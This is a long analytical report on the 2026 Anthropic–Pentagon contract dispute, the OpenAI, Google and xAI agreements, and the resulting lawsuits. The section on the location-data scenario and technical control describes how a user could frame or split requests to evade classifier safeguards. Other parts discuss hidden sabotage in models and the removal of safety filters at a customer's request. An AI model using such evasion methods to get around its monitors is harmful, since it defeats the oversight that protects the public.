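Amodei negotiated mainly with Emil Michael, a former Uber executive who was the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. They exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December to 4 March. *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) reports that Amodei's illness in December helped delay the talks.

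On 14 January, Michael wrote to restart talks, hoping Anthropic had revised its position. Amodei replied the next day with a detailed defence of the proposed limits. He said Anthropic had based them on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

Michael called the guardrails "just not workable", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). He also wrote that the Pentagon made "no distinction" between defensive and offensive weapons. He had a point, because the same air defence system can protect a city or an invading army. A supplier that allowed only defensive uses would have to judge whether each use was defensive.

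Amodei objected to the phrase "all lawful uses" because US law permits some of the domestic surveillance he wanted to rule out. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a concern about reliability as well as civil liberties.

The emails were mostly polite. On 15 February, Amodei wrote that some of Anthropic's intent might have "gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026). At one point, Michael offered "one more chance to align on core principles". Michael's financial disclosures showed that he held stock in xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, which was a possible conflict of interest.

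### The missile question and the Venezuela raid

Two conversations damaged trust more than the emails did. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the first, which took place in early December. Michael asked Amodei to imagine that hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and that Claude could help stop them. Amodei's answer outraged Michael.

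The two sides later gave "starkly different accounts" of the discussion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026). Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to a red line. This was probably the same discussion. Anthropic denies ever asking for an approval role in the Pentagon's operational decisions.

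Both sides may have described the conversation honestly. Anthropic may have thought it was being flexible by offering exceptions at short notice, whereas Michael pictured an officer on the phone to San Francisco during an attack. Even on Michael's account, the officer would not have needed to wait for an answer, because Anthropic could not block the use. The Pentagon could have used Claude first and argued about the contract afterwards, though no military wants to make plans that depend on breaking its contracts.

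The second conversation followed the US raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Michael told the online magazine Pirate Wires that it was the real "trigger point" in the talks. By his account, the military carried out the raid with help from Palantir, whose software uses Claude, and a senior Anthropic executive then asked someone at Palantir how Claude had been used. Michael took this as an attempt to get classified information, and said Anthropic had implied it might cut off an operation it disapproved of.

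The court record supports only part of this story. It confirms that an unnamed Anthropic executive commented to a software vendor about an operation. But according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's performance, the morality or legality of the operation, or something else. Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

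Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used its product, so it had to ask questions to check whether the Pentagon was keeping to the bans. But the company was already negotiating over forbidden uses, and its question about a secret raid must have looked to the Pentagon like the start of an inspection.

### Two threats and a refusal

By late February, both sides were also arguing in public. Amodei had published an essay in January calling for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies", and Hegseth had said the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

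Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth on 24 February. According to Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also said he had many other suppliers, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He did not say that Claude was unsafe or insecure.

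Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, Pentagon partners or any other federal agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, and make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

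Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. A supplier can be both, and a government has most reason to worry about an unreliable one when it can't do without the product. But the designation is meant for suppliers that might sabotage a system, and it would be odd to force a suspected saboteur to deliver more software.

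Some members of Congress objected to the Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic. On 26 February, the Office of Rep. Whitesides (2026) published a letter warning that threats to force changes to safety policies on a short deadline could lead the Pentagon to deploy AI more widely without sufficient guardrails. McIntyre reports in *Anthropic digs in on maintaining guardrails* that Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim accused Hegseth of using the Defense Production Act to "extort American companies".

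Amodei refused the same day, writing in a public statement that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" do as the Pentagon asked. He did not reject military work or even autonomous weapons in principle. He called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy" and said fully autonomous ones might also prove critical, but he objected that today's models were not reliable enough to run them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but it had not accepted.

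On surveillance, Amodei gave the example of data the government can buy without a warrant, such as records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations. Each record may reveal little, but AI can automatically combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He argued that this is legal only because the law has not caught up with the technology.

### Who decided, and what Anthropic had given up

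Amodei seems to have made the decision himself, with Heck closely involved. Amodei wrote the emails, attended the meeting and signed the refusal. The court's statement of facts does not mention a vote by Anthropic's board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, though he may have consulted them privately.

Anthropic had conceded a great deal by then and seemed willing to help the military fight. In June 2024, its exceptions for government agencies still excluded the "design or use of weapons". By February 2026, the Pentagon was using Claude for operational planning and cyber operations, and Anthropic was willing to give up almost every other restriction on GenAI.mil. According to Michael, it had also offered exceptions to the remaining bans. Anthropic had repeatedly promised to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

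Negotiations continued until the deadline. The last disagreement was about bulk data on Americans, according to The Decoder, which drew on reports in the New York Times and The Atlantic. Michael wanted permission to collect and process unclassified commercial data, such as location records and browsing histories. Anthropic offered instead to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which regulates spying for intelligence purposes, in return for terms of its own.

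If these reports are right, Anthropic's worry about surveillance had a real basis. Fortune reported that the Pentagon had denied intending to use Claude for either of the forbidden purposes. Michael might not have considered analyzing purchased data to be mass surveillance. But Amodei had given almost exactly this example the day before, so a promise that avoided the words "mass surveillance" but permitted the analysis would not have addressed his concern.

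### The measures of 27 February to 6 March

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Agencies that depended on it, such as the Pentagon, would have six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and threatened it with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition.

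A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also barred companies that did business with the US military from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence, but required Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months.

Civilian agencies began to comply that evening. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal staffing, blocked access to Claude at once. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible, and the Treasury followed on Monday. None of these agencies had been part of the negotiations over weapons or surveillance.

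Michael wrote the formal justification later, in a four-page memorandum on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But most of his reasons for calling the company a growing risk concerned how it had negotiated. He wrote that it had insisted on limits beyond those set by law, sought an approval role, become "increasingly hostile" in the press and questioned the use of its technology.

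The talks continued even then. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft, writing, "I think we are very close here." Later that day, Anthropic received Hegseth's letter stating that the designation was already in force.

The same day, news outlets published a leaked memo in which Amodei had described much of the messaging from OpenAI and the Pentagon as "straight up lies". Semafor reported that the memo spurred the administration to go through with the designation, but this is doubtful because court records show that Hegseth had signed it the day before. The leak may still have ended any chance of a late deal. Amodei spoke that week of "productive conversations" with the Pentagon, but Michael replied that no negotiation was active, according to Fortune (2026).

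The Pentagon's chief information officer then sent a memorandum telling the department's components to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days. The memorandum was dated 5 March according to the court, and 6 March according to Anthropic's brief. Hegseth also cancelled the agreement worth up to $200 million that Anthropic had won the previous July.

It was unclear how far the ban on contractors reached. Amodei (2026) argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter covered only Claude's use as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, so most customers were unaffected. Michael similarly said on a podcast on 6 March that Boeing was free to build commercial jets with Claude, but "I don't want Lockheed Martin using their model to design weapons for me". Hegseth's post a week earlier had forbidden both uses.

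### Should a supplier or the government set the limits?

The Pentagon can make a strong argument from democracy. Voters choose the president, who appoints the defence secretary, and Congress writes laws that bind them both, but nobody elected Amodei. Michael wrote on X that the Pentagon would not let "any BigTech company decide Americans' civil liberties". People can accept this principle whatever they think of the Trump administration, since a company that refuses to support surveillance under one president might refuse to help defend an ally under the next.

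The Pentagon also has a practical worry about depending on Anthropic. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" if it reserves control over lawful uses of software that a mission depends on. Ma (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* that Michael recalled a "whoa moment" when defence leaders realised how indispensable Anthropic had become and that they might lose access.

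Terms such as "mass surveillance" and "autonomous" are also imprecise. An officer who has to ask a lawyer whether a use is allowed may lose time, even if the software works perfectly. Missile defence is an awkward case for Anthropic because an interceptor may need to fire before a person can decide.

However, Anthropic had no veto that could stop an operation. Claude does not change after delivery, and Anthropic cannot reach a copy on the Pentagon's systems. If the Pentagon broke the terms, Anthropic could complain, sue or withhold new models. Withholding new models gave it some power, because Hegseth's January memorandum called for them within 30 days of their public release. A military that relied on Claude would soon notice if it stopped receiving new versions.

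The worry that Anthropic could build hidden limits into a model before delivery is harder to dismiss, because Claude's behaviour depends on training that customers can't fully inspect. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that the government raised this worry in court. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each model before approving it, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic also argued that a real saboteur would have quietly signed the contract. The worry is therefore a reason to test every supplier's models thoroughly, including those of companies that accept all the Pentagon's terms.

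Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons is strongest as a manufacturer's warning. Companies often state what their products are not fit for, and Anthropic knows more than its customers about how Claude fails. The Pentagon could answer that it knows more about weapons, tests them itself and has a strong reason not to field one that might kill its own troops. That answer is less reassuring because Hegseth told staff to put speed ahead of alignment.

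Amodei's statement did not say how reliable a model would have to be for Anthropic to drop its objection, which weakens the company's position. Without a test that both sides accept, Anthropic alone decides when a model is reliable enough. The joint research Amodei offered might have produced such a test.

A more accurate model would weaken his case against autonomous weapons but strengthen his case against surveillance, because it could build better profiles of more people. Anthropic also has no special expertise in surveillance. Whether the government should be able to buy and analyse its citizens' location data is a political question, and a company's contract is a poor way to settle it, because the contract binds only one supplier and the company can drop the clause whenever it likes.

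Amodei could reply that somebody has to act until Congress does. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, agreed that Congress "needs to weigh in" on a tool that could enable mass surveillance. The democratic argument is also weaker for surveillance than for weapons, because Congress had never voted to let the Pentagon profile Americans with AI. Existing laws merely didn't prohibit the purchase of data, and most were written before anyone could analyse so much of it cheaply.

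Anthropic's simplest defence is that a supplier may decline a job, leaving the customer free to hire someone else. On this view, Amodei was deciding only what his own company would do, and Hegseth could still use any lawful tool he found elsewhere. Hegseth nearly conceded this when he said he had many other vendors. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline.

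This defence holds only if Claude can be adequately replaced. Anthropic had been the first leading AI company on the government's classified networks, and the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude, so replacing it was evidently not easy. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two bans, a few executives would in effect have set national policy. The government would have had a better case for asking Congress to compel them, or for building its own models.

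The Pentagon also had the right to stop buying Claude, which nobody at Anthropic disputed. Ordinary procurement rules gave it several ways to do so. It could have terminated contracts for convenience, asked its main contractors to replace Anthropic as a subcontractor, or awarded future work to companies that accepted its terms. Any of these would have left military decisions to the government.

Hegseth instead used powers that Congress created to guard against sabotage, and tried to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The argument from democracy does not justify these bans, because they had no effect on a government that had stopped using Claude. A judge in California later found Hegseth's actions to be unlawful retaliation, while an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law, according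 to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

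## February to May 2026: the terms that OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted

By May 2026, OpenAI, xAI, Google and five more companies had accepted the wording that Anthropic had refused, agreeing to let the Pentagon use their products on classified networks for lawful purposes in general. OpenAI said it had still kept both of Anthropic's red lines and added a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring.

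Outsiders have to judge these deals from incomplete information. OpenAI published a few paragraphs of its contract. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* notes that the reported wording of Google's contract comes from one anonymous source, who spoke to The Information, a technology news site. In September, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on more than 400 pages that the outlet had sued to obtain, but the government had blacked out much of the text. Unpublished clauses, including definitions, could change the meaning of the public ones.

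### OpenAI's text of 28 February

The published excerpt begins by allowing use "for all lawful purposes". It then limits use for weapons and surveillance, but less strictly than OpenAI's red lines do.

OpenAI's red line is that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract forbids this only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous writers who consulted a national security lawyer, objects that the directive does not define "appropriate". The US government has called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary by weapon. In practice, the Pentagon decides when the clause applies.

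The contract also requires rigorous testing before anyone uses AI in an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. This partly addresses Amodei's worry about reliability, but the directive already required such testing.

The surveillance terms require the Pentagon to handle "private information" in line with the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, and with several laws and orders on intelligence. They also bar it from using the model for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. EFF asked what "unconstrained" meant, and according to whom. Techdirt argued that the government could call all its existing surveillance constrained, because every programme has some rules.

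The laws that the contract cites have not prevented mass surveillance in the past. For example, the government collected Americans' phone records nationwide for a decade under a provision of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (Laperruque, 2026, *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*).

OpenAI says the Pentagon can't escape these limits by changing the rules, because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". The published text clearly supports this only for Directive 3000.09, which the sentence about testing cites by its date, 25 January 2023. The text gives no such date for the other laws and policies, and its opening clause refers only to "applicable law".

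OpenAI's head of national security partnerships said the company had intended the contract to refer to the law as it stood at signing. A lawyer consulted by the Astral Codex Ten writers considered this interpretation highly unusual and doubted that the permitted uses would stay the same if the law changed. Tillipman (2026) argued more cautiously in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that nobody can assess the claim without the full agreement.

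Even if the freeze works, it does little to limit surveillance, because the government already believed that the law as of February 2026 let it buy Americans' data without a warrant. The freeze does more to limit weapons, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive and the freeze would hold it to the 2023 version, although that version is vague.

### The amendment of 2 March

The first version of the contract protected only "private information". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), this wording left the Pentagon free to use location records, browsing histories and financial data bought from brokers. After a backlash that included a customer boycott, Altman asked Michael to rework the contract.

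OpenAI published two new sentences on 2 March, before the parties had formally signed them. Under the first, consistent with applicable laws, the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. The second adds that the Pentagon understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including by buying or using commercial personal data.

This was an improvement on paper, because it named the kind of data that Michael had reportedly insisted on using in his talks with Anthropic three days earlier. It is not obvious why he would concede this to OpenAI. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new language showed the dispute with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". Alternatively, the Pentagon's lawyers may have thought the wording left them enough latitude.

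Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, identified two phrases that might do so. "Consistent with applicable laws" could mean that the clause prohibits only what those laws already prohibit, and "intentionally" might exclude cases where a broader task produces information about particular Americans as a by-product.

That by-product can be large. Laperruque describes how US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of them were American, the military obtained location data on nearly a million Americans and could still say it had not deliberately tracked any.

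The word "surveillance" may also cover less than it seems to. The government has long argued that the term covers collecting data but not searching data it already has. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would count compiling dossiers from federal and commercial databases as surveillance, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*. Carson is not neutral, because he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but Laperruque raises the same problem.

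OpenAI could reasonably reply that the amendment also mentions "tracking", "monitoring" and the "use" of purchased data. Most readers would conclude that it forbids the dossiers, and a court might agree. But the Pentagon interprets the contract first, and Tillipman expects that a court would rule on a disputed use only months or years after it happened.

OpenAI may also have misunderstood what the Pentagon was already doing. Katrina Mulligan, who leads the company's national security work, told a user on X that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to obtain or analyse commercial data at scale. But the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' location data, and its lawyers had approved the practice. If OpenAI's negotiators shared Mulligan's belief, that would explain why their first text did not mention purchased data.

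OpenAI announced another limit on 2 March. The Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. OpenAI did not publish a clause to this effect, and Carson doubted that one existed.

If the exclusion is binding, it is probably the strongest of the new limits, because it depends on who the user is and not on what anyone intended. But its boundaries are unclear. Laperruque asks whether an intelligence agency could have another part of the Pentagon run a task on its behalf, or use the model through a joint task force. Poulson found, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency*, that OpenAI also had an active $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command. Cyber Command is a military command, but Paul Nakasone, now on OpenAI's board, used to run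 both it and the NSA.

### Google's text of April

Google's deal became public on 28 April. Like OpenAI's, it amended a 2025 agreement, and it allows the Pentagon to use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". An official confirmed the "lawful use" language to the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026).

The contract also covers the two uses that Anthropic had refused. Under its terms, Google's technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and "should not be used for" them, "without appropriate human oversight and control". Experts told Fortune's Beatrice Nolan that this does not oblige the Pentagon to do anything. Lawyers who want to impose a duty normally write "shall not", as OpenAI's did. It is unclear whether the oversight condition applies only to weapons. If it applies to surveillance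 too, the sentence does not even discourage mass surveillance that a person supervises.

The agreement also denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Google's reviewers may have stopped the company's drone-swarm bid in February, but under this clause they have no say over how the Pentagon uses Gemini.

Google's terms differ most from OpenAI's on the model's safeguards. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its own safeguards, whereas Google must "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request", according to 9to5Google. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Nolan that if a safeguard blocks something lawful that the government wants to do, Google has to remove it.

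Bullock also thought OpenAI's contract gave some guarantee against mass domestic surveillance, which Google's lacks, but warned that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine that guarantee. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, considered Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

The duty to adjust filters doesn't fit very well with Google's description of the deal as access to its existing models, because a model whose safeguards change at one customer's request is not quite the standard product.

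A Google DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan anonymously was less worried about Gemini itself, which is too slow and too large to run on a drone. The researcher worried more that these terms would set a precedent for more capable models, and that companies would find it hard to tighten the terms later.

### xAI and the companies that signed in May

xAI signed before any of the others. On 23 February, Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that the company had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems, where Claude had been the only model available. Little else is known about its terms. Altman told OpenAI's staff that he assumed xAI would effectively tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want", but that is a competitor's guess.

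On 1 May, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* listed eight companies that had agreed to terms for its classified networks: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle, SpaceX (which now includes xAI) and Reflection, a start-up that had not yet released a model. The announcement describes the permitted uses only as "lawful operational use". Nolan reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia accepted terms similar to OpenAI's and xAI's, but it is unclear how strict those terms are because OpenAI and xAI may have accepted quite different limits.

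Microsoft enforced its standard ban on mass surveillance against the Israeli military, but it is not publicly known whether the ban applies to the Pentagon's classified work.

Senator Warren asked Hegseth in July for the full text of all eight agreements (Warren, 2026). She wanted to know whether the companies had identical terms and whether OpenAI's wording had changed between February and May. According to Warren, the Pentagon had given Congress no details beyond the lawful-use standard. No further amendment to OpenAI's surveillance clauses had become public by early December 2026.

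### One set of location data under four wordings

Suppose a Pentagon agency buys the location records of several million phones in the United States from data brokers. An officer gives the records to an AI model and asks for a profile of each owner that shows where they sleep, work and worship, and whom they meet.

| Wording | Does it forbid the profiles? | What could the supplier find out? |
|---|---|---|
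| Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans | Yes, as Anthropic understands it, even if the law allows them | Nothing directly, because Anthropic cannot see prompts or risk scores |
| OpenAI, 28 February | Probably not, if the Pentagon considers them lawful | Whatever its classifiers and cleared staff notice |
| OpenAI, 2 March | Yes on an ordinary reading, but the Pentagon could dispute it | The same |
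| Google, April | No, it only advises against mass surveillance | Unknown |

The legal position matters most under OpenAI's first text and Google's. In 2018, the Supreme Court required a warrant for some electronic location tracking. The government thinks it may buy similar data without one, and Laperruque notes that no independent court has ruled on such purchases. A company that permits every lawful use is therefore relying on the government's legal opinion, which it may never have seen because the government has never published its reasons.

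Anthropic's ban does not depend on that opinion, but its wording is also open to interpretation. The Pentagon could argue that analysing purchased records is not "surveillance", or that profiling a few thousand people is not "mass" surveillance. Anthropic would have trouble contesting either argument, because it would probably learn of the profiles only from a leak.

Under OpenAI's amended text, whether an agency can use the model depends partly on whether it is an intelligence agency. The Defense Intelligence Agency could not use the model at all without a new agreement. That exclusion presumably does not apply to Special Operations Command, which bought the prayer-app data, because it is not an intelligence agency.

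How the officer describes the task also matters. The amendment appears to forbid a request to profile Americans, because such a request is deliberate. But the officer could ask the model to find foreign spies among all the phones seen near a naval base. To do so, the model would have to examine thousands of Americans' movements, which the Pentagon could call incidental.

OpenAI has the best chance of noticing either request, because it runs classifiers on its own cloud. But a classifier would have to detect that the phones belong to Americans and that the records came from a broker. An officer could also submit a few phones at a time. OpenAI's cleared staff might understand what was happening, but secrecy rules could stop them from telling uncleared colleagues, much as they could for Google's cleared team in Israel.

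Google may not be able to see the requests. Even if Gemini refused to build the profiles, the Pentagon could ask Google to adjust the filter that caused the refusal.

### Can technical control replace a ban?

OpenAI argues that its deal protects the red lines better than Anthropic's did because it does not rely mainly on a usage policy. *Pentagon ends Anthropic talks, signs OpenAI classified AI deal* quotes Altman as saying that, if he had to choose, he would "rather rely on technical safeguards" than on documents.

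There is a good case for this, because a filter can stop a request before anyone acts on the answer, whereas a contract usually offers a remedy afterwards. Tillipman, who is critical of the deal, accepts that the safety stack may be its most meaningful protection. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company that objects to the government's conduct normally has to keep working and claim money later. Many of these AI deals are reportedly "other transactions", flexible agreements that leave the company with only the remedies it negotiated.

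Terminating the contract might not stop the military from using a company's model either. Officials reportedly said that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use its powers to keep the model until it had a replacement.

OpenAI's comparison with Anthropic also holds up fairly well. The blogger thezvi replied in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Claude Gov already had classifiers that could refuse requests, and engineers on site who could monitor them, but the federal court in California later found that Claude Gov's monitor could not block anything.

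Tillipman's main objection is that the safety stack may conflict with the rest of the contract. If it blocks a lawful use, either OpenAI's discretion or the Pentagon's right to use the system for all lawful purposes has to prevail, and OpenAI has not published the clause that would settle which. In a January memorandum, Hegseth told officials to use models without policy constraints on lawful military work. Those constraints could include trained refusals and filters as well as written rules.

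Altman did not sound as if OpenAI had a firm right to block such uses. He told staff he hoped having the best models would encourage the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". This reasoning makes the safeguards depend on OpenAI staying ahead of its competitors.

The Pentagon seems to have wanted fewer refusals from the start. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a contract document released by the government requested a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the document was a draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Even if OpenAI's account is right, the Pentagon asked for such a model and could ask again.

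The Intercept's documents include an OpenAI amendment dated 27 February. Its "System Oversight" section might settle some of these questions, but the government blacked out the whole section. The released Google and xAI papers have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, which may include oversight terms.

The cloud-only rule is also a weaker barrier to autonomous weapons than OpenAI suggests. Astral Codex Ten points out that a model in the cloud could steer a drone remotely, as human pilots already do. A slow or jammed connection would make this impractical for some weapons, but not all.

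OpenAI's cleared engineers are the remaining safeguard. Under the February amendment, they help government employees set up and use the system and can work in "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands. They may well notice misuse that a classifier would miss. But their job is to make the system useful to the people they would have to report, and a small group of engineers cannot watch the whole Pentagon. Altman also told staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions."

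Technical control can therefore enforce a ban but is a poor replacement for one. OpenAI's filters protect its red lines only as long as the company has the right to decide what they block, and that right has to come from the contract. Google's agreement shows that a customer can easily negotiate that right away.

In September, OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement rules out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions or directing autonomous weapons. OpenAI did not mention that the published clause on weapons is narrower.

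## March to December 2026: courts and Congress on a supplier's right to refuse

While its competitors signed agreements with the Pentagon, Anthropic sued over its designation as a supply-chain risk. It filed two lawsuits on 9 March 2026, one in California and one in Washington, because Hegseth had made the designation under two different statutes. Anthropic won the California case in August and lost the Washington case in September.

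### The two statutes

The older statute, now section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, began in the defence authorisation act for 2011. Congress feared that a globalised electronics industry had left Pentagon networks open to attack, for example through counterfeit or malicious code. The statute lets the defence secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command or weapons. It targets "an adversary" who might sabotage such a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it.

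The newer statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has a wider definition, which the D.C. Circuit's opinion sets out in full. The risk can come from "any person", and the list of possible acts ends with "otherwise manipulate" rather than the older statute's "otherwise subvert".

Under the 2018 Act, an agency must normally notify the supplier and hear its response before acting, although it can postpone this in an emergency. Section 3252 does not require notice to the supplier, but the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no milder measure would do, and tell congressional committees which milder measures the Pentagon considered. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the 2018 Act, so Anthropic needed two lawsuits.

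Before the rulings, no court had interpreted either statute, and the government was not known to have used them against an American company. By then, Lawfare had identified only one publicly reported use of these powers, a 2025 order that kept Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties, out of intelligence contracts.

The two courts soon ruled differently. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation, along with President Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during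 an active military conflict. The law firm Kilpatrick pointed out the tension between the two orders in *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit*.

### California: retaliation, no hearing and the wrong statute

In a final ruling on 27 August, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban were unlawful retaliation for protected speech.

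The government had argued that the case involved no speech, only a disagreement over contract terms. Lin replied that contract negotiations can raise matters of great public importance, and that Amodei was speaking about one when he publicly explained Anthropic's red lines. In examining why the government had acted, she noted that Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his post, and that Michael's memorandum listed the company's conduct in the press as one reason its risk had grown. She also found no discussion of a supply-chain risk in the record until the dispute had become public.

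That shifted the burden to the government, which had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was not persuaded, partly because the Pentagon had accepted the two bans for two years without treating them as a security risk. She also relied on a statement by the government's lawyers that the Pentagon feared secret changes to Claude regardless of the contract's terms. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by signing. This point seems weaker, because the Pentagon might well have trusted a company more once it had agreed to the terms.

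Anthropic also won on due process. The Constitution generally requires the government to give a company notice and a hearing before declaring it a security risk and taking away its eligibility for federal work, unless there is real urgency. Anthropic did not learn the factual basis for its designation until it sued. A hearing could have corrected an error in Michael's memorandum, which warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic has no technical means of doing so, and the government later stopped defending the claim.

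Lin concluded that section 3252 is aimed at hidden attacks. In her view, a supplier that openly insists on a contract term is not behaving like a saboteur, and she saw no reason to think that stubbornness in negotiations would lead to sabotage.

Hegseth had also skipped steps that the law requires. He wrote that no milder measure was available, but nothing in the record discussed milder measures, and neither did the six identical letters he sent to congressional committees. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment of Anthropic came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract with the company at the time.

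Lin suspected that the stated reasons were a pretext. Michael finished his memorandum one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new cybersecurity model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. The reported deployment makes it hard to believe that the government feared sabotage by Anthropic, though different officials may simply have wanted different things.

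The government entirely abandoned Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic, conceding that no statute authorised it. But Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none.

### Washington: what "manipulate" means

The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined.

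Katsas's reasoning depends on the word "manipulate" in the 2018 Act. He read it to include anyone who might shape how a product is designed or operates and so "deny" the Pentagon some of the product's functions, even without a bad motive. The court did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

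On this view, Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. The opinion notes that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and that the dispute over an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

Lin had considered similar evidence and given it little weight. The refusals she examined came from the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had not objected to the operation. She and Katsas disagreed partly about how much evidence a court should demand. Katsas asked whether the Pentagon had enough support for its worry about the future, while Lin looked for a concrete reason to expect sabotage.

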